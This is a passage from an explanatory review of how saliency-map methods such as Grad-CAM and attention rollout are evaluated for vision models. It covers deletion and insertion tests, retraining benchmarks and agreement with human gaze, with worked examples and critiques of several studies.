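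They tested this network on images containing two objects of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one in the unusable strip. They calculated the strength of the map in the strip as a percentage of its strength over the whole image, measuring strength as the square root of the sum of squared values. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on pairs of real photographs and 21.6 on generated images. A flat map would score about 49, so Grad-CAM favoured the usable part of the image. But a correct map would score zero, and of the eight related methods tested, only HiResCAM did. HiResCAM avoids the error because it doesn't average the gradients, and a feature's own gradient is zero wherever the feature can't affect the network's output.

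Other researchers have trained networks to produce chosen saliency maps, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained this one only to classify images. The error comes from Grad-CAM's formula. The patch-average version of Grad-CAM for vision transformers could have the same error, although the experiment covered only convolutional networks.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test checks a map against the model's output for altered images. The researcher ranks the pixels or patches by their heat, removes the highest-ranked ones in small steps, and records the probability of the class after each step. If the map has found what the output depends on, the probability should fall quickly. The usual summary is the area under the resulting curve:

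deletion area = ∫₀¹ P(class | image without its top fraction f) df

Suppose two maps of the same image give these results.

| Share of pixels removed | Probability using map A | Probability using map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If straight lines join the points, the area is 0.225 for map A and 0.55 for map B, so map A does better. An insertion test instead starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. In this test, a larger area is better.

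An area is hard to interpret without a baseline, because it depends on the model's initial confidence and on how easily any damage to the image lowers the model's score. The natural baseline is the area from removing pixels in random order.

The main objection to deletion tests is that masked images are unlike the ordinary photographs the classifier was trained on. If its score for "dog" falls when a black square covers the dog's head, the classifier may have depended on the head, or the square may have disrupted its computation in some other way. The shape of the removed region could also matter. A scattered map produces many small holes with many new edges, while a compact map produces one large hole, so two maps could get different areas under the deletion curve for reasons unrelated to their faithfulness.

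Some methods also optimise the same quantity that the test measures. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that search for important regions by masking the image and measuring the model's response. The search can use the model's score when only a given set of regions is visible, or combine that score with the effect of covering those regions. Insertion and deletion curves record the same quantities. Search methods lead on these tests partly because they choose regions by the test's own criterion. A high score shows that the search succeeded, but it is weaker evidence about how the model handles the unmasked image.

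### Retraining after removal

To address the objection about unfamiliar images, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network in a benchmark called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher makes a map for every image, removes each image's highest-ranked pixels, and trains a new network on the altered images, so missing pixels are a normal part of its training data. If the new network is much less accurate than one trained after random removal, the highlighted pixels must have carried useful information. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several methods did about as well as a random ranking on this benchmark.

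ROAR's weakness is that it tests a different network from the one the maps describe. Suppose a classifier recognises bicycles by their wheels, and its maps correctly mark the wheels. A new network trained on the images with the wheels removed could learn to recognise the handlebars and stay accurate. ROAR would then score the maps poorly, although they were right about the original classifier. Removing pixels can also reveal the label. If a map traces the outline of a bird, the removal leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise.

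ROAR therefore measures whether the highlighted pixels contain information that can't be recovered from the rest of the image. This is useful to know about a dataset but only indirectly related to what one trained network uses. According to Poolpol and colleagues, later work found that filling the removed areas with a fixed value can distort the results. This led to ROAD, a test designed to keep altered images closer to the training data.

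Vision transformers allow another solution, attention masking. The researcher blocks the chosen patches within the attention computation, so other tokens get no information from them. This needs no filler, which could add misleading colours or edges. The model may still be unused to missing patches, so masking does not fully solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

### A Grad-CAM map no better than chance

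Jia and colleagues ran deletion tests on images of semiconductor wafers. Each image is a 64 by 64 grid showing which chips on a wafer failed, and its label is one of nine patterns, such as "scratch" or "edge ring". They trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, from scratch on these images, each split into 256 patches 4 pixels wide. They deleted pixels by setting them to zero, the background value. On 198 images, they compared deleting pixels in the order ranked by attention rollout, in the order ranked by Grad-CAM, and in a random order.

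| Order of removal or insertion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.689 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| Random | 0.480 | 0.480 |

Rollout clearly found pixels that mattered to the prediction, while Grad-CAM did no better than chance. Removing the 5% of pixels that rollout ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.36 on average. The result for rollout held up across three training runs, with an average deletion area of 0.211 (lower is better). Raw attention from the last layer alone scored 0.367, so combining the layers helped.

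Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to rollout being closer to the model's own operations, but a simpler possible explanation is that the Grad-CAM map was empty. They took its features from the transformer's last layer, and the example they show is blank, which they describe as expected for a network that isn't convolutional. But using the final patch tokens also produces a blank map, because those tokens receive no gradient. Nishankar and colleagues chose an earlier point in the layer to avoid this. If Jia and colleagues used the final tokens, every pixel would have had the same heat, so the score would necessarily have been near chance. They confirmed that the gradients were not zero for their two convolutional networks, but don't mention checking ViT-Tiny.

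The score of 0.492 is therefore weak evidence against the versions of Grad-CAM that avoid this problem. But Grad-CAM also did poorly on the convolutional networks, where the gradients were not zero. It scored 0.486 on a version of ResNet-18 and 0.544 on DenseNet-121, while a random order scored 0.498 and 0.508 respectively. On the ResNet, the maps had nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner for every type of defect.

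RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks in the study, including 0.093 on ViT-Tiny. It therefore found some important pixels that rollout missed. But RISE had an advantage because it makes its maps by setting regions to zero, which is also how the test removed pixels.

Rollout lost its advantage when the researchers blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero. Its deletion area rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on the ResNet became the best of the four pairings of method and network, at 0.559. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small defect leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognise, which penalises maps that locate the defect precisely. Zero naturally means background on wafers, which is a good reason to trust the zero-fill result more, but ordinary photographs have no such neutral value.

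### Thirteen methods on eight architectures

Most early evidence about saliency maps came from convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues checked whether a ranking of saliency methods on one architecture predicts the ranking on another. Their benchmark included ResNet-50 and seven transformers, among them ViT-B/16, Swin and two sizes of EfficientViT, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute. Eleven of the 13 methods worked on every network, but Rollout and AttnLRP worked only on ViT-B/16.

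For each network, Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by how often the brightest point of the map fell inside a box around the object. The rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.35 and was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT. Grad-CAM's brightest point was inside the box for 98% of images on ResNet-50 but only 55% on that EfficientViT, slightly below the rate for a random point. Grad-CAM++, a variant with a more complicated weighting, fell from 97% on ResNet-50 to 49% on ViT-B/16. They attribute this drop to a division in its formula. When attention links every patch to every other, the denominator can come close to zero, which turns small numerical errors into large weights.

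A near-perfect box-based score is also little reason to prefer one method to another, because many methods get close to the maximum. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored at least 92%, because the boxes were large and central. Grad-CAM scored 100% on Swin, yet only 51% of its heat lay within the object's exact outline. By this stricter measure, a gradient method called VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

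Nishankar and colleagues also measured faithfulness in two ways. For one of these, faithfulness correlation, they altered 224 pixels at a time, 20 times per image, and checked whether the network's score fell most when the altered pixels had the most heat on the map. A perfect method would have a correlation of 1, but the average for every combination of method and network was between −0.072 and 0.085. The differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57).

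These results do not show that all the maps are equally unfaithful, since this version of the test seems to have been unable to detect a good map. The altered pixels made up less than half a percent of the image, so each change probably had little effect on the score. The results also look almost exactly like noise. Correlations computed from twenty pairs of unrelated numbers would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the observed spread between images was 0.22 to 0.25. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings and note that others might give different results.

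Their other measure, the faithfulness estimate, alters pixels in larger groups of 448. Its scores varied more between methods, but not consistently. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on the transformer MaxViT. The overall difference between methods just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), and Nishankar and colleagues treat it as inconclusive.

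Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much each map changed after small changes to the image. Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, scoring 0.090 compared with 1.939 for Grad-CAM (lower is more stable). But a map that never changed would score perfectly, and they describe rollout's maps as nearly flat. In the wafer study, DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps were also very stable, although deleting the highlighted pixels had no more effect than deleting random ones.

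### Breast scans and the choice of filler

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the filler matters when a model classifies breast MRI scans. Their model divided each scan into slices, processed the slices with a vision transformer and combined the results to label the scan as no lesion, benign or malignant. For 116 test scans, they removed patches in steps of 5% and compared four ways of removing them. The table includes gradient attention rollout, which uses gradients to make the rollout map depend on the class.

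| Method | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

These are deletion areas, so lower is better. With black patches, every method did about as well as a random order. The patches were set to a value far below anything in the real scans and probably disrupted the model wherever they were. A researcher who used only black patches would conclude that none of the maps worked, but with attention masking, Grad-CAM clearly beat the random order (0.336 compared with 0.512).

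The best method also depended on how much of the test was counted. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied over the whole test, and gradient attention rollout was slightly better over the first 30% of removals, but the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch without replacing it with an artificial value and separates the methods more clearly. The first reason is stronger, since a test can separate methods clearly without measuring faithfulness well.

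HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM with all four fillers, even though it was the only method that didn't highlight the strip the model couldn't use in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues. Giving no heat to irrelevant regions is an advantage, but a method that does this can still rank the relevant regions in the wrong order. Averaging gradients, as Grad-CAM does, can cause errors but may also reduce noise.

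Another pitfall is comparing maps that depend on the class with maps that do not. A deletion test usually follows the probability of one class, which favours methods that use that class's score. To isolate this advantage, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific map over all three labels, counting negative gradients as positive. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than ordinary rollout's 0.413. They conclude that class-specific methods owe part of their advantage to information about the class. A user needs that information to find out why the model chose "malignant" instead of "benign", so the original comparison is fair for that purpose.

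### Foot ulcers and a very small difference

*TransUNet-GradCAM* (Asare, Sagoe and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM and rollout on a network that outlines diabetic foot ulcers in photographs. The network has convolutional layers at both ends and a six-layer transformer in the middle. Grad-CAM used the convolutional features, while rollout used the transformer's attention.

Grad-CAM fitted the wounds much better, placing 87.1% of its heat inside the area that experts had marked, compared with 10.2% for rollout. But it did worse on faithfulness, which Asare and colleagues measured by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. Over 200 images, the average score was −0.116 for Grad-CAM and −0.069 for rollout. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038) but small, with a Cohen's d of 0.15 in rollout's favour, so the average difference was 0.15 times the standard deviation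 of the per-image differences. If those differences followed a bell curve, rollout would have done better on about 56% of images.

One reason not to rely on this result is that the difference was not significant with 50 images (p = 0.058) and became significant only with the larger sample. If the researchers added images because of the first result, the later p-value overstates the evidence.

Both scores were also negative, which is a bad sign for both methods. A random order should score about zero, because removing random pixels and adding random pixels produce the same images in reverse. In the wafer study, for example, both areas for ViT-Tiny were 0.480 when the order was random. Asare and colleagues interpret scores closer to zero as more faithful, but by that standard a random map would count as highly faithful. Rollout may only have performed less badly than Grad-CAM.

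It is also unclear how much the network needs its transformer, the part that rollout describes. When Asare and colleagues trained a version without the transformer, its average overlap with the expert outlines was 0.808, compared with 0.804 for the full network, and the difference was not significant. The full network may still have used its transformer, since the smaller one could have learned a different solution. But this result gives no reason to think that the transformer's attention is the main explanation for the network's outlines.

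The study is good evidence that how well a map fits the wound is a different property from how faithfully it tracks what the model computes, but it is poor evidence that rollout is the more faithful method in general.

### Why the studies disagree about rollout

The four studies don't agree on whether rollout or Grad-CAM is more faithful.

| Study | Measure | Grad-CAM | Rollout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
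| Jia and colleagues, wafers | Deletion with zeros, lower is better | 0.492 | 0.221 | 0.480 |
| Poolpol and colleagues, breast MRI | Deletion with attention masking, lower is better | 0.336 | 0.413 | 0.512 |
| Nishankar and colleagues, photographs on ViT-B/16 | Faithfulness estimate, higher is better | 0.013 | −0.120 | Not given |
| Asare and colleagues, foot ulcers | Insertion minus deletion, higher is better | −0.116 | −0.069 | About 0 expected |

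The sharpest conflict is between the results for rollout in the wafer study and in the benchmark of 13 methods. On wafers, rollout was far better than both Grad-CAM and a random order. In the benchmark, rollout on ViT-B/16 had the lowest faithfulness estimate of the 13 methods, and the brightest point of its map fell inside the object's box only slightly more often than a random point would.

A blank Grad-CAM map would explain why Grad-CAM did so badly in the wafer study, but not why rollout did well there but badly in the other study. The images probably account for part of that difference. A wafer image usually contains one pattern of defects on a simple background, so most of what the class token gathers may be relevant to the label. A photograph of a dog may also contain grass, a fence and a person, and a rollout map can include all of them because it is the same for every class.

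The measures also differ. Rollout's poor localisation on photographs does not contradict its good deletion result on wafers, because a model might depend on the background. The faithfulness estimate is closer to a deletion test, but its results were inconsistent across networks, so rollout's last place on one network is not strong evidence.

Jia and colleagues provide a more useful comparison, because they also tested rollout on photographs of industrial products such as carpets and metal nuts, again using ViT-Tiny and setting deleted pixels to zero. This time rollout's deletion area was 0.770, worse than Grad-CAM's on the other three networks, which ranged from 0.413 to 0.671. RISE also lost its advantage on some networks. On the ResNet, its deletion area was 0.886, compared with 0.413 for Grad-CAM.

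Rollout's success on wafers therefore did not carry over, even within one study that used the same deletion procedure. The researchers changed the images, the number of labels and the training, which now started from a model pretrained on ImageNet, among other things, so the results can't show which change was responsible. Still, a good score for rollout on one model and dataset is not a reason to trust it on another.

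The product photographs also came with exact outlines of the defects, marked by people. Rollout's maps overlapped with these outlines more than those of any other pairing, scoring 0.244 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.141 for the next best. However, rollout's maps did worst in the deletion test.

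## How highlighted regions are compared across models and with people

Jia and colleagues measured one form of human agreement, overlap with hand-drawn outlines, alongside deletion. A map's agreement score depends on the model, the saliency method, the task researchers gave people, and the metric used to compare the two heatmaps.

### What a human reference map records

Researchers collect human responses to images in several ways, and each records something different.

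| Kind of record | What people do | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | View an image while an eye tracker follows their eyes | Where they looked, and for how long |
| Clicks | Click on the most important point, or click to uncover parts of a blurred image | The places they chose |
| Drawn masks | Mark the regions that matter to a label | What they judged important |
| Expert outlines | Trace an object or abnormality | Where the thing named by the label is |
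| Ratings | Judge a finished heatmap | Whether the heatmap looks right to them |

Ratings measure plausibility but do not produce a reference map. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, for example, three radiologists viewed Grad-CAM heatmaps beside 912 scans and assessed whether each heatmap marked the tumour, missed anything of concern or highlighted something irrelevant.

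Looking at an image region, judging it important and needing it to identify the object are different things. Someone identifying a bird might look first at its eye out of habit, mark the wing bars as the important feature, and still recognise the bird with its wings covered. Eye tracking would therefore highlight the eye, while a mask drawn by the person would cover the wing bars. To find out what the person needed, a researcher would have to hide parts of the bird and see whether the answer changed. Experiments in which people uncover a blurred image click by click come closest to this test.

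Expert outlines don't show which parts of an image people need to make a judgment either. A radiologist asked to outline an enlarged heart will trace the heart, but a heart is only enlarged relative to the chest around it. A model that correctly compared the two would depend on regions outside the outline.

Gaze also depends on who is looking and why. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, a study from the University of Padova, used three sets of gaze recordings:

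- For photographs of birds, 25 people with no special knowledge of birds compared two similar species. They then had three seconds to decide which of the two a new photograph showed.
- For 1,083 chest X-rays, a single radiologist read each image without the patient's clinical history.
- For 120 photographs of faces, 20 people looked freely for three seconds, with no question to answer.

The bird recordings partly depend on which two species each person had just compared. The X-ray recordings can't be used to measure how much radiologists differ from one another. The face recordings show where people look at a face, but people may look elsewhere when identifying its expression.

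Some studies compare human gaze with a model's prediction of where people will look. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) asks GPT-4o to predict where people would look during ten seconds of free viewing. GPT-4o returns about 20 to 25 weighted points, which software turns into a heatmap called the "AI saliency map". Comparing this heatmap with real gaze tests how well GPT-4o predicts where people look, but not which regions its own answers depend on. The heatmap is therefore not a saliency map in the sense used for the other methods.

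### From two heatmaps to one number

A saliency map and a human reference map usually differ in size and scale, so researchers process both before comparing them. Stefani and colleagues used these steps:

1. Enlarge or shrink both maps to the same grid.
2. Replace negative values with zero.
3. Rescale each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.
4. Divide each map by its total, so that its values sum to one.
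5. Compute the score.

Each step can affect the result. Resizing can't add detail that the original map lacked. In the Padova study, the Grad-CAM maps began as 14 by 14 grids and the vision transformer's as 28 by 28, so the transformer's maps could mark smaller features regardless of how faithful either method was. Negative values are dropped because gaze data has none to compare them with, but this removes any evidence against the label.

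Rescaling can exaggerate small differences. If a map's values run from 0.50 to 0.51, rescaling stretches them across the full color range. A single unusually low value can have the opposite effect, because it sets the minimum and leaves the rest of the map nearly flat.

Measuring overlap also requires a threshold that divides each map into marked and unmarked regions. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History*, examined how much this threshold matters. Schneider used seven methods to make maps for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, and compared them with boxes people had drawn around saints, symbols and other subjects in artworks. For each map, Schneider drew the smallest possible box around the largest highlighted area and measured its overlap with the human-drawn box.

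Schneider notes that a fixed threshold gives unstable conclusions because the best value varies with the method, the dataset and even the concept. The study therefore tested thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9 and reported the best result for each method. This is fairer than using one arbitrary threshold, but a user without the human boxes could not have identified the best threshold for each method.

Which method does better also depends on how much overlap counts as a success. On one of the two collections, Grad-CAM succeeded 27% of the time and Grad-CAM++ 24% when the required overlap was 0.3. When it was 0.5, Grad-CAM succeeded 7% of the time and Grad-CAM++ 12%. A claim that one method locates saints better than another should therefore include the cut-off.

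### Overlap, correlation and similarity

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU. If A is the region marked by the saliency map and B is the region marked by people, then:

IoU = area in both A and B / area in A or B or both

Suppose two regions each cover 50 cells and share 25. Together they cover 75 cells, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 25/75, or about 0.33. An IoU of 1 means the regions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. A low score can have several causes, including a difference in size. A saliency map that completely covers a small tumour but has ten times the tumour's area has an IoU of 0.1.

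Pearson correlation compares the full heatmaps without a threshold. If P(u) and Q(u) are the two maps' values at position u, and each map has mean μ:

r = Σ (P(u) − μ)(Q(u) − μ) / √[Σ (P(u) − μ)² × Σ (Q(u) − μ)²]

The means are equal because both maps sum to one over the same grid. The correlation is positive if places with above-average heat in one map tend to have above-average heat in the other. It is 1 if the maps have an exact increasing linear relation, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Adding a constant to a map, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the correlation.

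Jensen-Shannon similarity treats each map as a way of distributing a fixed amount of heat. It compares both maps with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

similarity = 1 − ½ Σ P(u) log₂[P(u)/M(u)] − ½ Σ Q(u) log₂[Q(u)/M(u)]

The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no overlap. Adding a constant to every value in a map and rescaling the map to sum to 1 changes this result but not the correlation.

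A small invented example shows how much these measures can disagree. Map P has slightly higher values on the left side of a four-cell image, and map Q has slightly higher values at the top.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map P | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Map Q | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The mean is 0.25, so every value is 0.03 above or below it. The maps deviate in the same direction in the top-left and bottom-right cells and in opposite directions in the other two. The products of these deviations cancel, so the correlation is exactly 0.

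For Jensen-Shannon similarity, the top-left and bottom-right cells add nothing to the divergence. Each of the other two cells adds ½ × [0.22 × log₂(0.22/0.25) + 0.28 × log₂(0.28/0.25)], or about 0.0026, so the similarity is about 0.995. If a threshold keeps the two highest-valued cells in each map, only one of the three cells selected across the maps is in both, so their IoU is 0.33.

These maps get a near-perfect similarity because both are almost flat, even though knowing which cells are hotter in one doesn't help predict which are hotter in the other. A high similarity can therefore show that two maps highlight the same place only if at least one of them is concentrated enough to highlight a place.

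### The same four networks with two saliency methods

In *Shared Interest...Sometimes* (2023), Morrison, Mehra and Perer asked whether convolutional networks or transformers match people better, and whether the answer depends on the saliency method. They used 100 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 20 classes. A previous user study had produced a mask for each photograph by combining many people's responses.

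Morrison and colleagues made maps for two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and EfficientNet B6, and two transformers, Swin and CaiT. For each, they used both Grad-CAM and XRAI, a gradient-based method that scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels. The table gives the average IoU with the human masks.

| Network | XRAI | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Swin | 0.079 | 0.264 |
| CaiT | 0.082 | 0.101 |
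| ResNet-101 | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| EfficientNet B6 | 0.221 | 0.189 |

With XRAI, both convolutional networks matched people significantly better than either transformer did. With Grad-CAM, Swin, a transformer, had the highest score of all, more than three times its score with XRAI. Swin's two scores used the same network, photographs and human masks, so the difference between them comes from the saliency method.

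Morrison and colleagues describe the Grad-CAM result as the opposite of the XRAI result, which slightly overstates the difference. With Grad-CAM, Swin's lead over ResNet-101 was not statistically significant, and the other transformer, CaiT, had the lowest score, so transformers did not score higher in general.

Averaged over the four networks, Grad-CAM scored 0.192 and XRAI 0.145, a significant difference, but XRAI did better on EfficientNet. Morrison and colleagues limit their conclusion about Grad-CAM to the layers they used, which is sensible because the choice of layer can change a transformer's map so much. They found the same pattern in the photographs that all four networks had placed in the same class, so disagreements about the label don't explain the results.

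Besides IoU, they measured how much of the highlighted region lay inside the human mask and how much of the human mask the highlighted region covered. For Swin with Grad-CAM, these averaged 0.511 and 0.347. The designers of these measures interpret a high value of the first as showing that the model relies almost entirely on features people marked. That holds only if the map is faithful. With XRAI, the first measure fell to 0.255 for Swin, although changing the saliency method can't change which features the network relies on.

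The best IoU in the table, 0.264, is low, but the study doesn't include a human baseline, such as how well one person's mask matched another's. Without one, it is hard to say whether that score is poor or close to what two people would reach.

### Birds, chest X-rays and faces

The Padova study compared a ResNet-50, a ViT-Base and a Vision Mamba, which processes patches in sequence and carries forward a running summary instead of letting every patch attend to every other. Stefani and colleagues trained all the networks only on labels and used the gaze recordings only for comparison, so no network was directly trained to match where people look.

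The saliency maps for the ResNet came from Grad-CAM and two related methods. One of these two, Score-CAM, masks the image with each feature map and measures how the class score changes, instead of using gradients. The maps for the ViT came from the method by Chefer and colleagues, which combines relevance, gradients and attention. The maps for the Mamba came from MambaLRP, a version of relevance propagation designed for that kind of network.

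The table gives Jensen-Shannon similarity to human gaze, followed by correlation, for test images.

| Network and method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.62, 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.57, 0.69 | 0.74, 0.35 | 0.63, 0.71 |
| ViT, Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.54, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.46 |
| ViT with frozen layers, same method | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.65, −0.04 | 0.44, 0.28 |
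| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 0.34, 0.13 | 0.82, −0.01 | 0.36, −0.11 |

Stefani and colleagues conclude that a network's architecture strongly affects how its maps compare with human gaze. But they used a different saliency method for each architecture, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. The Mamba network's maps might differ from the others because it uses different parts of the image, or because MambaLRP produces a different kind of map whatever network it is applied to.

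The ResNet results suggest that the choice of saliency method has a large effect on measured similarity to gaze. On chest X-rays, switching the same ResNet from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM raised its similarity from 0.55 to 0.74, a bigger difference than that between the ResNet with Grad-CAM and the ViT. A fairer comparison would apply at least one method to every network, as Morrison and colleagues did, although a method that suits one architecture may work badly on another. Occlusion would partly avoid this problem because it needs only the images and the model's output.

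An overall score can also hide an important difference, as it did with the face photographs. People looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while the ResNet's maps emphasised the mouth and cheeks. The correlation with Grad-CAM was still 0.68, perhaps because both maps favoured the face over the background. Stefani and colleagues suggest that the ResNet relies disproportionately on the mouth compared with people. But the network had to classify expressions, whereas the people were only looking. People trying to tell happy faces from sad ones might have looked at the mouth more.

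Stefani and colleagues also compared the networks' maps with one another. The correlation between the ResNet's Grad-CAM maps and the ViT's maps was 0.74 for birds, 0.70 for faces and 0.22 for chest X-rays. The Mamba's maps had almost no correlation with either network's (−0.04 to 0.16). Stefani and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the Mamba uses a fundamentally different visual logic, but the change of method could also explain the low correlations.

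Agreement between models does not imply agreement with people. For example, two networks could both highlight a part of the background that people never look at.

### The frozen transformer

Stefani and colleagues trained one version of the ViT in full. In another, they froze the pretrained layers and trained only the class token and the final classifier. Both versions used the same saliency method, so comparing them does not mix differences in architecture with differences in method.

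On chest X-rays, freezing the layers raised the similarity to the radiologist's gaze from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 73.8%, or eight more mistakes on the 107 test images. Stefani and colleagues conclude that agreement with human gaze and accuracy don't always rise together, and that researchers should report them separately. They also suggest that freezing could give more stable and meaningful explanations in medical imaging.

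The results support the first conclusion better than the second. Freezing raised the similarity, but the correlation with the radiologist's gaze fell from 0.16 to −0.04, from a slight match to none. Freezing may have made the maps more spread out, which can raise their similarity to a broad gaze map without better matching where the radiologist looked. For birds and faces, freezing reduced agreement with people on both measures. It also lowered accuracy on faces from 97.9% to 70.2%.

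### A similarity of 0.82 and a correlation of zero

The Mamba's map had the highest similarity to the radiologist's gaze, 0.82, although the Mamba was the least accurate single network on chest X-rays, at 63.6%. The map's correlation with gaze was −0.01. To explain why similarity and correlation differ, Stefani and colleagues say the map is "correct in where it looks" but does not show how strongly the model looks at each place. They think the two maps cover almost the same region but have unrelated patterns of intensity inside it.

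The four-cell example also combines high similarity with zero correlation, but neither of its maps picks out a region. Both cover the whole image almost evenly, so they match only in having some heat everywhere.

Suppose the image has four more cells that both maps leave empty, so that the maps now share a highlighted region. The original four cells keep their values, and their intensities are still unrelated. The similarity stays at 0.995, but the correlation rises from 0 to 0.97 because both maps now have above-average heat in the same half of the image. If two maps share a region much smaller than the image, their correlation will usually be clearly positive, even when their intensities within the region are unrelated. It would be near zero only if the intensities within the region were negatively correlated strongly enough to cancel this effect.

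A correlation of −0.01 therefore counts against the claim that the Mamba's map highlighted the region the radiologist looked at. The similarity of 0.82 more likely arose because both maps spread their heat thinly over much of the X-ray. Suppose each map spreads its heat evenly over the same share of the image, but at unrelated positions. Their similarity then equals that share, so a similarity of 0.82 would mean that each map covered 82% of the image. Real maps are less uniform, but the calculation shows how a map could score high without singling out the region the radiologist looked at.

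The four-cell example leaves out the rescaling step, which would turn map P into (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and map Q into (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), lowering their similarity to 0.5. However, the Padova images had about 200,000 pixels, so a few very dark pixels could set the minimum and leave a map nearly flat.

Stefani and colleagues also describe the Mamba's X-ray maps as highly localised, based on the examples they inspected. This is hard to reconcile with a similarity of 0.82 unless the gaze maps were concentrated in the same places. In that case, the correlation should have been clearly positive. The similarity scores also varied very little between images, with a standard deviation of 0.017, compared with 0.134 for the ResNet with Grad-CAM. Nearly flat maps would produce such steady scores. Researchers could check this explanation by scoring an even map against the same gaze recordings. If it also scored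 about 0.8, the Mamba's score would provide very little information about location.

### Captioning models and a human baseline

In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) built four image-captioning models from interchangeable parts, which reduced the problem of mixing architectures and methods. The encoder, which processes the image, is either a ResNet-101 or a ViT-B/16. The decoder, which writes the caption word by word, is either a transformer or an LSTM, an older design with a running memory. All four models had the same training data and settings, and the maps came from the decoder's attention over a 14 by 14 grid.

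The researchers recorded the gaze of 49 people looking at 200 photographs that each contained at least one person. In the Describe task, 22 people described the whole scene aloud. In the Social task, the other 27 chose a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. The models wrote captions for the same two tasks.

Christian and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation and compared it with a human baseline, the average correlation between two people's gaze maps for the same photograph. This baseline was low, at 0.272 in the Social task and 0.248 in the Describe task, so a model's correlation of 0.22 in the Describe task is 89% of the human baseline. A model could exceed the baseline, because an average over many people's gaze maps can predict a new person's gaze better than one person's map does.

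The table shows agreement as a percentage of the human baseline. The last two columns show the agreement that remains after the researchers statistically controlled for people's tendency to look at the centre of a photograph.

| Source of the map | Social | Describe | Social, centre removed | Describe, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet encoder, LSTM decoder | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
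| ViT encoder, LSTM decoder | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| ResNet encoder, transformer decoder | 74% | 61% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT encoder, transformer decoder | 57% | 48% | 52% | 36% |
| Average gaze on other photographs | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
| Outlines of the people shown | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |

The decoder affected the match with human gaze more than the encoder did, and models with an LSTM decoder matched best. But their maps were almost flat. On a scale where 1 means equal attention to every patch, they scored about 0.999, equivalent to attending to 195 of the 196 patches. Human gaze was equivalent to about 18 patches in the Social task and 26 in the Describe task. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so a map can score well even if its values barely differ.

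The transformer decoders concentrated their attention more, at the equivalent of 91 to 148 patches, but matched the location of human gaze less well, even though the researchers chose the attention head that agreed best with people from each decoder's 32. Christian and colleagues also found that blurring the maps raised every model's agreement by between 3.5 and 14.4 percentage points of the baseline. Blurring a finished map doesn't change the model, so this increase comes only from how the researchers process the map.

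In the Describe and Social tasks, simple maps that used no trained model's attention scored higher than all four models. In the Describe task, people's average gaze on the other 199 photographs reached 94% of the baseline without using anything from the photograph itself. In the Social task, outlines of the people in the photograph reached 98%. A score of 89% is therefore not strong evidence that a model processes images as people do. The four models' maps still agreed somewhat with people's gaze after the researchers removed the effect of the centre, so they carried some information about each photograph. In the Describe task, the ViT encoder also moved ahead of the ResNet among models with an LSTM decoder after this correction.

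The task changed where people looked. The correlation between the average gaze maps for the two tasks was 0.66, so the same photograph had a different human reference map for each task. The LSTM models' maps changed less between tasks than people's did (correlations of about 0.75), and the transformers' maps changed much more (about 0.35). These differences would not show up in a study that used only one task.

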